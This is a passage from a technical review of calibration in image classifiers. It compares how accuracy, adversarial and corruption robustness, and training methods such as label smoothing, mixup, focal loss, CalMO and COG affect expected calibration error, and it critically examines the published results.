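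Robustness rankings did not carry over reliably between datasets either. Jung and colleagues found that rankings under FGSM agreed somewhat across datasets, but the correlations for multi-step attacks such as PGD were close to zero or negative. PGD robustness on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor predictor even of PGD robustness on another dataset, and we have little reason to expect it to predict calibration there.

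### Rankings after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling almost completely changed how the networks ranked on ECE. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between ECE before and after scaling was nearly zero across the topology designs. The results were similar on the other two datasets and among the transformers. For the six standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, the correlation was negative.

Two things probably contribute to this. Scaling removes the general overconfidence that dominates ECE beforehand, and the remaining error is small, so chance has more influence on the ranking. Tao and colleagues found that ECE after scaling doubled when they used 100 bins instead of 15 and rose fivefold with 500, while ECE before scaling changed much less. Chance error grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, so it would rise by a factor of about 2.6 with 100 bins and 5.8 with 500,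 close to the increases they found after scaling. The rankings with 100 and 500 bins also barely agreed with each other.

A near-zero correlation therefore doesn't prove that networks differ consistently in calibration after scaling. They may be almost equally well calibrated, with their order determined by noise. In either case, someone who plans to fit a temperature gains little from knowing which network had the lowest ECE before scaling. A robustness measure that predicts ECE before scaling may not predict it afterwards.

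### 326 published ImageNet models

Hesse and colleagues instead collected already trained models that differed in architecture, training data and training recipe. They measured accuracy, calibration error, the three kinds of robustness, how evenly accuracy and confidence were spread across classes, how much a model relied on objects rather than backgrounds and on shape rather than texture, and the number of parameters. They measured robustness relative to clean accuracy, combined ECE and ACE into one calibration error, and did not rescale the models' confidences.

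These are Spearman's correlations across all 326 models:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with calibration error | *p*-value for calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Robustness to domain shift | 0.35 | 0.25 | below 0.01 |

More accurate models were slightly better calibrated, but the relationship is too weak to be useful. With a correlation of −0.12, the more accurate of two randomly chosen models would be the better calibrated one about 54% of the time. The *p*-value of 0.03 is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance if accuracy and calibration were unrelated. It was calculated as if the models were independent, although many are closely related.

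The sign of this correlation depended on the type of model. More accurate convolutional networks tended to be worse calibrated and more accurate transformers better calibrated, but neither relationship was statistically significant.

Of the three kinds of robustness, only robustness to domain shift correlated significantly with calibration error. Models that coped better with drawings, silhouettes and similar images tended to be worse calibrated on ordinary photographs, so using this robustness as a proxy for good calibration would be misleading. Vision-language models such as CLIP probably account for part of the correlation, because they combine very high robustness to domain shift with very high calibration error.

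### Matched comparisons

To look for causes, Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of models matched, as far as possible, on everything except one feature. Each cell below gives the average without the feature and then with it.

| Feature | Models per group | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness | Domain-shift robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
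| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
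| A2 training recipe | 19 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.41 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.30 | 0.0044 → 0.0026 |
| Vision-language model | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

Models trained on the larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, were more accurate and better calibrated, with *p* below 0.05 for the change in calibration in both rows. Minderer and colleagues had found that the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on the calibration of BiT models after temperature scaling. The two results are compatible, because Hesse and colleagues did not scale the confidences and matched models less closely. For example, they matched an ordinary ResNet-50 with a BiT model that had a similar design but a different training recipe.

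Self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabeled images, improved accuracy and all three kinds of robustness. Average calibration error rose, but not significantly. Choosing the pretrained models for their robustness would therefore not have ensured better calibration.

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training raised the average calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068. This is weak evidence of harm, since Hesse and colleagues report only that *p* was below 0.2. In their results for individual models, the error rose in 8 of the 11 pairs. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 11 independent pairs would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. The pairs are also not fully independent, because two of the standard models appear twice.

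The size of the change depended on the architecture. Calibration error roughly doubled or more than doubled in the three transformer pairs, for example from 0.0030 to 0.0083 in a Swin Transformer. It changed little in the six ConvNeXt pairs, rising by at most 0.0009 and falling by at most 0.0020. The standard ConvNeXts already had high calibration errors, between 0.0064 and 0.0089, so there was less room for adversarial training to increase them.

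#### The A2 recipe

A2 is one of three recipes that combine modern training techniques. It trains for 300 passes through the data, compared with 100 for A3 and 600 for A1. With A2, calibration error fell and adversarial robustness rose, but two other kinds of robustness collapsed, including corruption robustness, which almost vanished. Three details make this result less convincing.

Most of the apparent gain in adversarial robustness disappears under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks that Hesse and colleagues also ran. The standard models scored 0.03 on this test and the A2 models 0.05, compared with 0.68 for adversarially trained models. Across the full collection, the two measures of adversarial robustness had a rank correlation of 0.64, and switching to AutoAttack left all the statistically significant correlations unchanged.

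The recipe may not fully explain the collapse under corruption. Two standard models in the same comparison, ResNet50d and SENet154, had corruption scores of 0.05 and 0.09 without the recipe, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.51. Something else about how these models were trained or tested may have contributed.

ResNet50d, SENet154 and EfficientNet-B4 account for about three-quarters of the total fall in calibration error. All three had unusually high calibration error under their standard recipes. A2 made calibration error slightly worse in all five plain ResNets, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152.

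### Repeating earlier findings

Several of Hesse and colleagues' results contradict earlier studies. To test whether the choice of models was responsible, they repeated four earlier comparisons with models similar to the originals. Grabinski and colleagues (2022) had found that adversarial training improves calibration, and Minderer and colleagues had found that longer training harms it. Guo and colleagues had found that newer, more accurate networks were worse calibrated. Liu and colleagues (2025) had found that adversarially robust models also resist corruption and domain shift.

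| Earlier finding | Result with similar models | Result in the larger survey |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training improves calibration | ECE of 0.088 with it and 0.272 without | Calibration error rises in 11 pairs, weakly |
| Longer training harms calibration | ECE of 0.040 for standard ResNets, 0.103 for A2 and 0.085 for A1 | Calibration error falls with A1 and A2 in 19 models |
| More accurate networks are worse calibrated | Not repeated: 78.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.05, and 77.1% with 0.06 | Correlation of −0.12 |
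| Adversarial robustness goes with corruption robustness | Correlation of 0.65 | Correlation of 0.01 |
| Adversarial robustness goes with domain-shift robustness | Correlation of 0.69 | Correlation of −0.08 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies differed because they used too few kinds of model. The last two rows support this well, since a strong relationship in one group disappeared in the full collection. The row on accuracy is much weaker evidence because it compares only two networks.

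The ECE figures in the first two rows are hard to reconcile. In the first row, the standard group of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet averages 0.272. In the second, five standard ResNets, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, average only 0.040. If the models were the same in both rows, the Wide ResNet would need an ECE of more than 0.6 to produce the first average. The two rows may have used different trained versions, but the very large benefit in the first row is hard to trust.

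The second row doesn't isolate the effect of longer training either. A1 trains twice as long as A2 but had a lower ECE, and both recipes differ from standard training in more ways than length.

This row also shows a problem with the combined calibration measure. For the five ResNets, A2 raised plain ECE to about 2.6 times its standard value, but in the results for individual models, their combined calibration error rose only about a quarter, from 0.0021 to 0.0026. The combined error is the geometric mean of ECE and ACE, so ACE must have fallen by roughly 40%, assuming both calculations used the same trained models. The survey's main result for A2 could therefore hide much worse calibration of the top answer.

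### Why the surveys disagree

Tao and colleagues' results suggest that the combined measure could weaken correlations in general. On ImageNet16-120, rankings by a class-wise error with equal-mass bins, the same kind of measure as ACE, correlated negatively with rankings by other measures. If ECE and ACE also rank ImageNet models in opposite orders, multiplying them would cancel part of any relationship either has with accuracy or robustness. Hesse and colleagues could check this by reporting the correlations for ECE alone.

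The definition of robustness explains only part of the disagreement. Dividing by clean accuracy reverses one ranking in Jung and colleagues' search results. The designs chosen for clean accuracy had higher raw accuracy on corrupted images, 56.9% against 56.6%, but those chosen to resist FGSM kept a very slightly larger share of their clean accuracy. However, the top 1,000 designs on CIFAR-10 probably differ so little in clean accuracy that dividing by it would rarely matter for an attack such as PGD. The division also didn't remove the influence of accuracy in the ImageNet survey, where accuracy still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.62 with relative robustness.

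A larger difference is that accuracy predicted calibration among the top CIFAR-10 designs but barely did so among the ImageNet models. A robustness measure that partly reflects accuracy would therefore correlate with ECE in the first group, but accuracy would contribute almost no such correlation in the second.

Part of the reason is the range of error rates. An overconfident network's ECE can be no higher than its error rate. The accurate CIFAR-10 networks had ECEs near that maximum, so ECE had to fall as accuracy rose. ImageNet models make many more mistakes, so their ECE can vary more. The ResNet-152 in the replication table, for example, has an error rate of about 22% and an ECE of 0.05, less than a quarter of the maximum.

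The training recipe probably matters even more. Tao and colleagues' designs all followed the same recipe on each dataset, so they are likely to err in the same direction. The ImageNet collection mixes recipes that push confidence up with others that push it down, and calibration error can change greatly between similar models. MnasNet, a small convolutional network, appears in four sizes:

| Relative width | Accuracy | Calibration error |
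|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.0041 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.0185 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.0022 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.0187 |

Accuracy rises steadily with width, while calibration error rises, falls and rises again. Width alone can hardly explain this, so the training recipes probably differ. Two large ResNeXt models show a similar difference. The 64x4d version is more accurate than the 32x8d version (83% against 79%) and scores higher on all three kinds of robustness, but its calibration error is almost seven times as high (0.0196 against 0.0029).

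The positive result for robustness therefore comes from an unusually uniform group of small, highly accurate networks, all trained in one way and tested on small images in ten classes. Within the top 1,000, accuracy also tracked ECE, and measuring it takes much less compute than measuring performance under attack. PGD robustness may add information about calibration when weaker designs are included, but nobody has shown that this holds for another training recipe or dataset, or after temperature scaling.

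## Training choices that move accuracy and calibration together or apart

Trained networks usually differ in many ways at once, so the effect of a training choice is clearer in experiments that change only that choice. In most of these experiments, changes that reduce memorisation of the training data improve both accuracy and calibration. Changes that merely lower confidence improve calibration only if the network was overconfident, and some of them reduce accuracy.

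### The calibration generalization gap

A network's test error is its training error plus the difference between the two, called the generalization gap. Carrell and colleagues divide calibration error in a similar way:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|$$

This inequality always holds, and its last term is the calibration generalization gap. Carrell and colleagues report that networks trained on cross-entropy have training ECE close to zero, even when they still misclassify many training images. They also report that the calibration gap in these networks is no larger than the gap between test error and training error. If both claims hold, the error gap is an upper bound on test ECE.

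Three invented networks show how this can make accuracy and calibration move together or apart:

| Network | Training error | Test error | Ceiling on test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0% | 12% | 0.12 |
| Large, with randomly altered training images | 5% | 9% | 0.04 |
| Small | 14% | 15% | 0.01 |

Altering the training images makes them harder to memorise, so the large network becomes more accurate and the upper limit on its calibration error falls. Switching to the small network lowers the limit again but adds six percentage points of test error. The limit depends on how much worse the network does on new images than on the training images, regardless of how accurate it is.

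Carrell and colleagues tested the claims on CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They trained some networks for 100 passes over a small set of 500 to 10,000 images, and others on fresh images throughout, so that they could not memorise them. Test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors when the images were fresh, but the final test ECE rose almost in proportion to test error when the networks reused a small set.

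In a single run on 10,000 images, ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images for roughly the first thousand updates, although test error was still above 20%. For part of the run after that, test error kept falling while test ECE rose. The calibration gap stayed below the error gap throughout training for all the architectures tested, including ResNets, vision transformers and DenseNets.

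Part of this is arithmetic. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The calibration gap is then the error gap minus the drop in average confidence from training to test images. Suppose the first network in the table has an average confidence of 1 on training images and 0.97 on test images. Its test ECE is 0.97 − 0.88 = 0.09, which is the error gap of 0.12 minus the 0.03 drop in confidence.

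Carrell and colleagues say that neither claim is universal, and other experiments contain exceptions. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracked a small network on CIFAR-10 and found that its training ECE rose well before it fell towards zero. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) trained a ResNet-50 that correctly classified 77.9% of ImageNet's training images and 75.8% of its test images. The error gap was 2.1 points, but the test ECE was 3.4%, so either the training ECE was at least 1.3% or the calibration gap exceeded the error gap. The ceiling also doesn't cover test images from a different source. The first claim fails by design when the training targets are set below full confidence.

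### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the usual target, 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with a softer one. For *K* classes and a strength α, the target for class *k* is

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha/K.$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target for the true class to 0.91 and for each other class to 0.01. Under one-hot targets, a network that already classifies an image correctly can always lower its loss by raising the true class's logit. Under smoothed targets, the loss is lowest when that logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, and a larger gap raises the loss.

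Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared it with temperature scaling:

| Task | Network | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| English–German translation | Transformer | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

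Label smoothing with α = 0.1 hardly changed accuracy, which went from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. In translation, smoothing improved output quality but worsened log-loss, and the network trained without smoothing had the lower log-loss at every temperature tested.

Training with a target of 0.91 can produce calibrated confidence on test images, though not on training images. A network that fits these targets exactly classifies every training image correctly with a confidence of 0.91, so its training ECE is 0.09. On test images, it makes mistakes that it did not make in training. The underconfidence built into the targets then offsets the overconfidence that comes from memorising, and the test ECE is low if the two are about equal.

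The right strength therefore depends on how accurate the network will be. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tried five strengths on each dataset. The lowest ECE came at α = 0.01 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where their network was 95% accurate, and at α = 0.09 on CIFAR-100, where it was about 64% accurate. When they trained a network on more CIFAR-10 images, the best strength fell.

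Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, did not make this adjustment and used α = 0.1 for a ResNet-101 on every dataset. ECE fell from 26.6% to 4.1% on CIFAR-100 but rose from 3.3% to 6.8% on SVHN, even though accuracy on SVHN improved from 95.8% to 96.0%.

### Mixup and focal loss

*On Mixup Training* (2019) examined mixup as a way to improve calibration. Mixup trains the network on pairs of images blended in random proportions. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, its target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Targets are rarely exactly 1, which restrains the network's confidence, and inputs rarely repeat, which makes memorising harder.

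Focal loss changes the loss instead of the data. If *p* is the probability the network gives to the true class, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

which is cross-entropy multiplied by a factor that shrinks as *p* grows. With γ = 3, an image with *p* = 0.9 counts for a thousandth of its usual loss, so the network gains almost nothing by becoming surer of it. Wang and colleagues credit Mukhoti and colleagues (2020) with the finding that networks trained this way are already well calibrated.

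Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. In a two-class problem with γ = 3 and unlimited data, the network minimises its loss by giving a probability of 0.70 to a class whose true probability is about 0.96. As with label smoothing, the network can be calibrated only if overconfidence from memorising the training data offsets this underconfidence.

Singh and colleagues compared all three methods with ordinary cross-entropy. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in percent. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

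| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Mixup | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 95.6 / 2.8 / 92.1 | 95.4 / 2.8 / 73.6 | 95.8 / 3.7 / 89.0 | 95.1 / 1.7 / 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 79.6 / 8.5 / 87.1 | 78.7 / 8.2 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 3.6 / 85.8 | 79.0 / 3.1 / 86.6 |
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), VGG-16 | 84.1 / 9.6 / 87.2 | 84.1 / 6.4 / 85.9 | 84.9 / 3.7 / 86.2 | 83.2 / 6.9 / 85.9 |
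| CUB-200 (bird species), ResNet-50 | 81.5 / 6.7 / 87.0 | 81.2 / 4.4 / 86.1 | 82.7 / 7.0 / 85.2 | 80.6 / 4.2 / 85.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.8 / 3.4 / 86.8 | 76.0 / 5.9 / 85.1 | 76.7 / 1.8 / 86.5 | 74.4 / 8.2 / 85.2 |

Mixup raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points in all five rows. It lowered ECE in three of them and raised it slightly in the other two. Focal loss lowered accuracy in all five rows but improved ECE everywhere except on ImageNet.

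Focal loss lowered accuracy more in Wang and colleagues' experiments. At the strength that gave the lowest ECE, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and 13.7 on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts. This is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, though part of its size comes from choosing the strength for calibration alone. *h-calibration* lists lower accuracy as a general drawback of methods that alter training, a description that fits focal loss much better than mixup.

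### Training on calibration itself

None of these three methods measures calibration during training. A more direct approach is to add calibration error to the loss, but plain ECE is unsuitable because a small change in confidence can move a prediction abruptly into the next bin. Karandikar and colleagues (2021) proposed soft calibration objectives that vary smoothly. One is a soft-binned ECE, in which each prediction can belong partly to several bins. Another softens a loss from *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020).

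Krishnan and Tickoo sort the predictions in each training batch by whether they are right and whether the network is certain. They measure the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, and their loss is the negative natural log of that share. If a batch of 100 has 70 right and certain predictions and 12 wrong and uncertain ones, the share is 0.82 and the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. For training, they replace the counts with smooth quantities. For example, a right and certain prediction adds its confidence multiplied by a number that shrinks as its uncertainty grows. They add this loss, with a chosen weight, to the usual training loss.

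Krishnan and Tickoo's loss mainly rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, since it reaches zero only when every right answer is certain and every wrong one uncertain. A network that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but if all its answers count as certain, their loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Soft-binned ECE rewards calibration but not separation, so training also needs a loss that rewards accuracy.

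*h-calibration* points out that binned objectives also set no target for individual predictions, so a network can be calibrated under one set of bins and miscalibrated under another. Small batches make this worse. A batch of 128 spread evenly over 15 bins puts about nine predictions in each. At a true accuracy of 0.8, a bin that size shows a gap of about 0.11 by chance, which is more than the ECE of most networks in the table.

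### Overshooting into underconfidence

These methods lower confidence whether or not it is too high, so they can worsen calibration when a network was barely overconfident to begin with. Singh and colleagues' ImageNet network had not memorised its training set, and both label smoothing and focal loss raised its ECE, probably by making it underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, where the networks were less accurate, ECE rose from 3.4% to 8.1% with cross-entropy but fell from 5.9% to 3.6% with label smoothing and from 8.2% to 4.8% with focal loss. These falls are consistent with underconfidence, since lower accuracy reduces an underconfident network's calibration error. Wang and colleagues' focal-loss network on CIFAR-10 needed a temperature of 0.76, another sign of underconfidence.

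Combining methods makes overshooting more likely. Wen and colleagues put the point in the title of a 2021 paper, *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. Averaging three independent, calibrated models that were each right 80% of the time produced an underconfident ensemble with an ECE of 0.19, as calculated earlier. Now suppose the three models are just as accurate but overconfident, with a confidence of 0.95 on a two-class task:

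- In the 52% of cases where all three agree, the average confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy 0.98.
- In the 48% where they split two to one, the majority answer has an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.80.

The ensemble's ECE is now 0.09. Its accuracy is 89.6% in both cases, but it is better calibrated when its members are overconfident, each with an ECE of 0.15, than when they are perfectly calibrated. Correcting each member's overconfidence with mixup or label smoothing would remove the error that averaging would otherwise cancel.

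Kalampalikis and colleagues found a similar effect when they added label smoothing to their own calibration method. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.3%, but ECE rose from 1.1% to 7.4%. Modern training recipes often combine several such techniques, which may be why some recent ImageNet models are underconfident.

### What lower confidence can cost

Regularisation may bring average confidence to the right level by discarding information about which answers are doubtful. Singh and colleagues argue that penalising confidence pushes right and wrong answers towards the same value. Their AUROC figures support this most clearly for label smoothing on CIFAR-10, where AUROC fell from 92.1% to 73.6% while accuracy and ECE barely changed. The Brier score, which is a proper score, also worsened, from 0.074 to 0.085. A hospital that sends its least confident cases to a doctor would catch fewer mistakes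 with the smoothed network.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) similarly reported in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for catching errors by filtering out low-confidence answers.

Singh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but it is much weaker than their measurements. The ECE of an overconfident network is its average confidence minus its accuracy. They replace accuracy with a formula containing AUROC and conclude that better separation lowers ECE. But the formula gives the accuracy of guessing from the network's confidence whether each answer is right, averaged over many thresholds, rather than the accuracy of the network itself. For a network with an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 90%, it gives 57%. If average confidence and accuracy stay fixed, changing AUROC does not change the ECE of a network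 that is overconfident in every bin.

#### Less room for rescaling

Wang and colleagues make a related objection. They agree that regularised networks are better calibrated straight after training, but found that temperature scaling improves them less. Each cell below gives accuracy, ECE and ECE after temperature scaling, in percent:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
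| SVHN | 95.0 / 3.03 / 0.72 | 95.2 / 1.84 / 1.35 | 94.8 / 1.01 / 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 / 6.43 / 0.95 | 90.1 / 2.72 / 2.54 | 87.8 / 3.00 / 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.6 / 19.53 / 1.35 | 63.7 / 2.27 / 1.37 | 60.4 / 2.34 / 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 72.9 / 20.82 / 3.11 | 72.8 / 5.85 / 5.22 | 59.2 / 3.82 / 3.77 |

In every row, cross-entropy has the highest ECE before scaling and the lowest after it, although the difference from label smoothing after scaling is negligible on CIFAR-100.

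To find out why, they recorded when the network began classifying each training image correctly without later getting it wrong, which roughly indicates how hard the image is. After ordinary training, the largest logits covered a wide range and still differed between easy and hard images. After label smoothing, they fell within a narrow range and differed little between easy and hard images. Temperature scaling can widen that range, but it cannot separate images whose largest logits are the same.

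They also tried the opposite of regularisation. Their inverse focal loss, −(1 + *p*)^γ log *p*, puts extra weight on images the network already gets right, and it made networks more overconfident. After temperature scaling, though, those networks had lower ECE than cross-entropy ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best loss to use before temperature scaling can therefore be a poor choice without it, which agrees with Berta and colleagues' advice to train for refinement and correct the calibration afterwards.

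#### How far the objections reach

The damage depends on the method and its strength. Singh and colleagues also tested a mild penalty on confident outputs. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, it lowered ECE from 2.8% to 2.2% and raised AUROC from 92.1% to 92.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.1 points. On ImageNet, mixup lowered AUROC by 0.3 points and raised accuracy by 0.9 points.

AUROC can fall even when a network improves, because each network's AUROC compares its confidence on its own mistakes and right answers. Suppose a network makes ten mistakes in 100 answers, five with low confidence and five with the same high confidence as its right answers. Its AUROC is 0.75. A better network gets the five low-confidence cases right, with high confidence, and still makes the other five mistakes. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but its AUROC drops to 0.5 because the remaining mistakes have the same confidence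 as the right answers. The refinement part of the Brier score is about 0.047 for both networks. This effect might explain some of mixup's lower AUROC, but it cannot explain label smoothing's large drop on CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not improve.

Wang and colleagues' objection matters only to people who can rescale a network's outputs, which requires labelled data held out from training. Without rescaling, their CIFAR-100 network has an ECE of 19.5% when trained with plain cross-entropy and 2.3% when trained with label smoothing. But this comparison is biased towards the regularised networks, because Wang and colleagues chose each regularisation strength by its ECE on the test data.

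A separate dispute is whether label smoothing in a teacher network harms distillation to a student. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing erases the teacher's information about how much an image resembles the other classes. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained with dropout, another form of regularisation (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher one (0.91% against 0.74%). *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) also finds that smoothing removes some information within each class, but reports that the relations between classes survive and that distillation still works. It reports exceptions when there are many classes or when some classes have far fewer examples than others.

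### Margins, curvature and a new training objective

Morosini and colleagues try to improve calibration by changing the quantity that they think drives it, the margin. An image's margin is the logit of its true class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is negative when the network is wrong. The robust margin is the smallest margin that any image within a set distance of the original would have. They define

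$$Q = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\text{robust margin}}\right]$$

and prove that, with *K* classes,

$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q.$$

The proof bounds the gap between confidence and accuracy for each prediction separately. For a right answer, confidence falls short of 1 by at most $(K-1)e^{-\text{margin}}$, by the definition of the softmax. For a wrong answer, the exponential is at least 1, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy of zero is at most 1. Averaging over predictions gives the bound, and using the robust margin can only increase the right-hand side.

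A second theorem uses the same *Q* to bound sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves as the network's weights change. Sharpness is at most $2C^2(K-1)Q$, where *C* limits how fast the logits can change with the weights. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, its training ECE is also at least *Q*/*K*, with *Q* calculated from ordinary margins on those images, so ECE and *Q* must then shrink together.

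This might explain a pattern they saw when they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. Training ECE and sharpness rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. On test data, the correlation was at least 0.96 for three optimisers but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the sizes of its updates in different directions.

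Sharpness does not appear to cause the miscalibration. SAM, an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, kept sharpness low, but its training ECE peaked about as high as with ordinary gradient descent. Muon did not keep the loss flat, yet its peak was much lower. Its training ECE then fell almost to zero while its test ECE stayed high, the kind of gap that Carrell and colleagues describe.

On test data the bound is too loose to explain much. Each wrong answer adds at least 1 to the sum behind *Q*, so with ten classes the right-hand side is at least nine times the error rate. It therefore exceeds 1, the maximum possible ECE, once the error rate is above about 11%. Every network in Morosini and colleagues' main comparison had an error rate of at least 14%. They do not claim that the bounds are tight.

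Their training objective, CalMO, adds two penalties to cross-entropy. One grows when the network's probabilities change under a small adversarial change to the image. The other grows when the margin is sensitive to small changes in the pixels. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 updates with each of four optimisers, using fixed penalty weights that they had not tuned:

| Optimiser | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, CalMO |
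|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 0.020 | 0.017 |

CalMO improved both accuracy and calibration every time, although the change with SAM was smaller than the variation between runs. SAM with plain cross-entropy did better on both measures than CalMO with SGD or AdamW, so switching from either of those optimisers to SAM helped more than adopting CalMO.

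The networks were also not very accurate for CIFAR-10, where many of the catalogue designs in Tao and colleagues' survey exceed 90%. Morosini and colleagues report that cross-entropy training peaked well before 10,000 updates and then got worse, so almost any effective regularisation might improve both accuracy and calibration. The comparison also has no temperature-scaled networks, so it doesn't show whether CalMO would still help after that simple correction.

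### Training the classifier and the calibrator together

Recalibration normally begins after training, so it cannot influence what the network learns. Kalampalikis and colleagues' method, COG, trains the network and the calibrator together on the same images with the same cross-entropy loss. The only difference is that the calibrator learns more slowly. The calibrator can be a temperature or something more flexible, but they recommend using the network's existing final layer, which amounts to ordinary training with a lower learning rate for that layer. On CIFAR-100, that rate was a hundredth of the rate for the other layers.

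They trained a ResNet-101 from scratch on three datasets, with five runs of each method. The cells give accuracy and ECE with ten bins:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | COG, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.8% / 3.3% | 96.0% / 6.8% | 95.8% / 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% / 7.4% | 90.1% / 6.4% | 89.9% / 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% / 26.6% | 65.8% / 4.1% | 70.5% / 8.0% |

On CIFAR-100, COG greatly improved both accuracy and calibration. On SVHN it improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced ECE by two points but also reduced accuracy by about half a point.

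The ordinary network was trained differently, though. Its learning rate was 0.0001, while the main part of the COG networks started at 0.001 on these datasets, and the COG rates fell tenfold every ten epochs (passes through the data). The COG networks would therefore have changed very little after about 30 epochs, which limits memorising much as stopping early would. Some of the gain may come from this schedule rather than from the slower final layer.

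Temperature scaling also performs suspiciously poorly in this comparison. It left an ECE of 18.9% on CIFAR-100, whereas it brought the ECE of Wang and colleagues' cross-entropy network, which had nearly the same accuracy, down to 1.35%. A single temperature can set the average confidence at almost any level, so the fit may have gone wrong. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling, which fits a matrix of weights to the logits on held-out data, reached 90.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.7%, better than COG on both.

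On CIFAR-100, adding label smoothing to the recommended version of COG further raised its accuracy to 72.7% and lowered its ECE to about 6.9%. Every method with a lower ECE was less accurate. A version of COG that used several extra layers as the calibrator had an ECE of 4.0% but an accuracy of 64.8%. A method that retrains the last layers in a second stage and averages over uncertain weights had an ECE of 2.3% but an accuracy of 52.7%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the recommended version of COG did worse than ordinary training, with an average accuracy of 68.8% against 74.3% and a Brier score of 0.50 against 0.45 (lower is better).

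The evidence that COG removes the need for held-out calibration data is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes the trade-off between accuracy and calibration, which it partly shifts to corrupted images. There is better evidence that CalMO improves accuracy and calibration together, but so far only for small networks whose accuracy after ordinary training was well below what is possible on CIFAR-10.

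## Adversarial robustness and calibration

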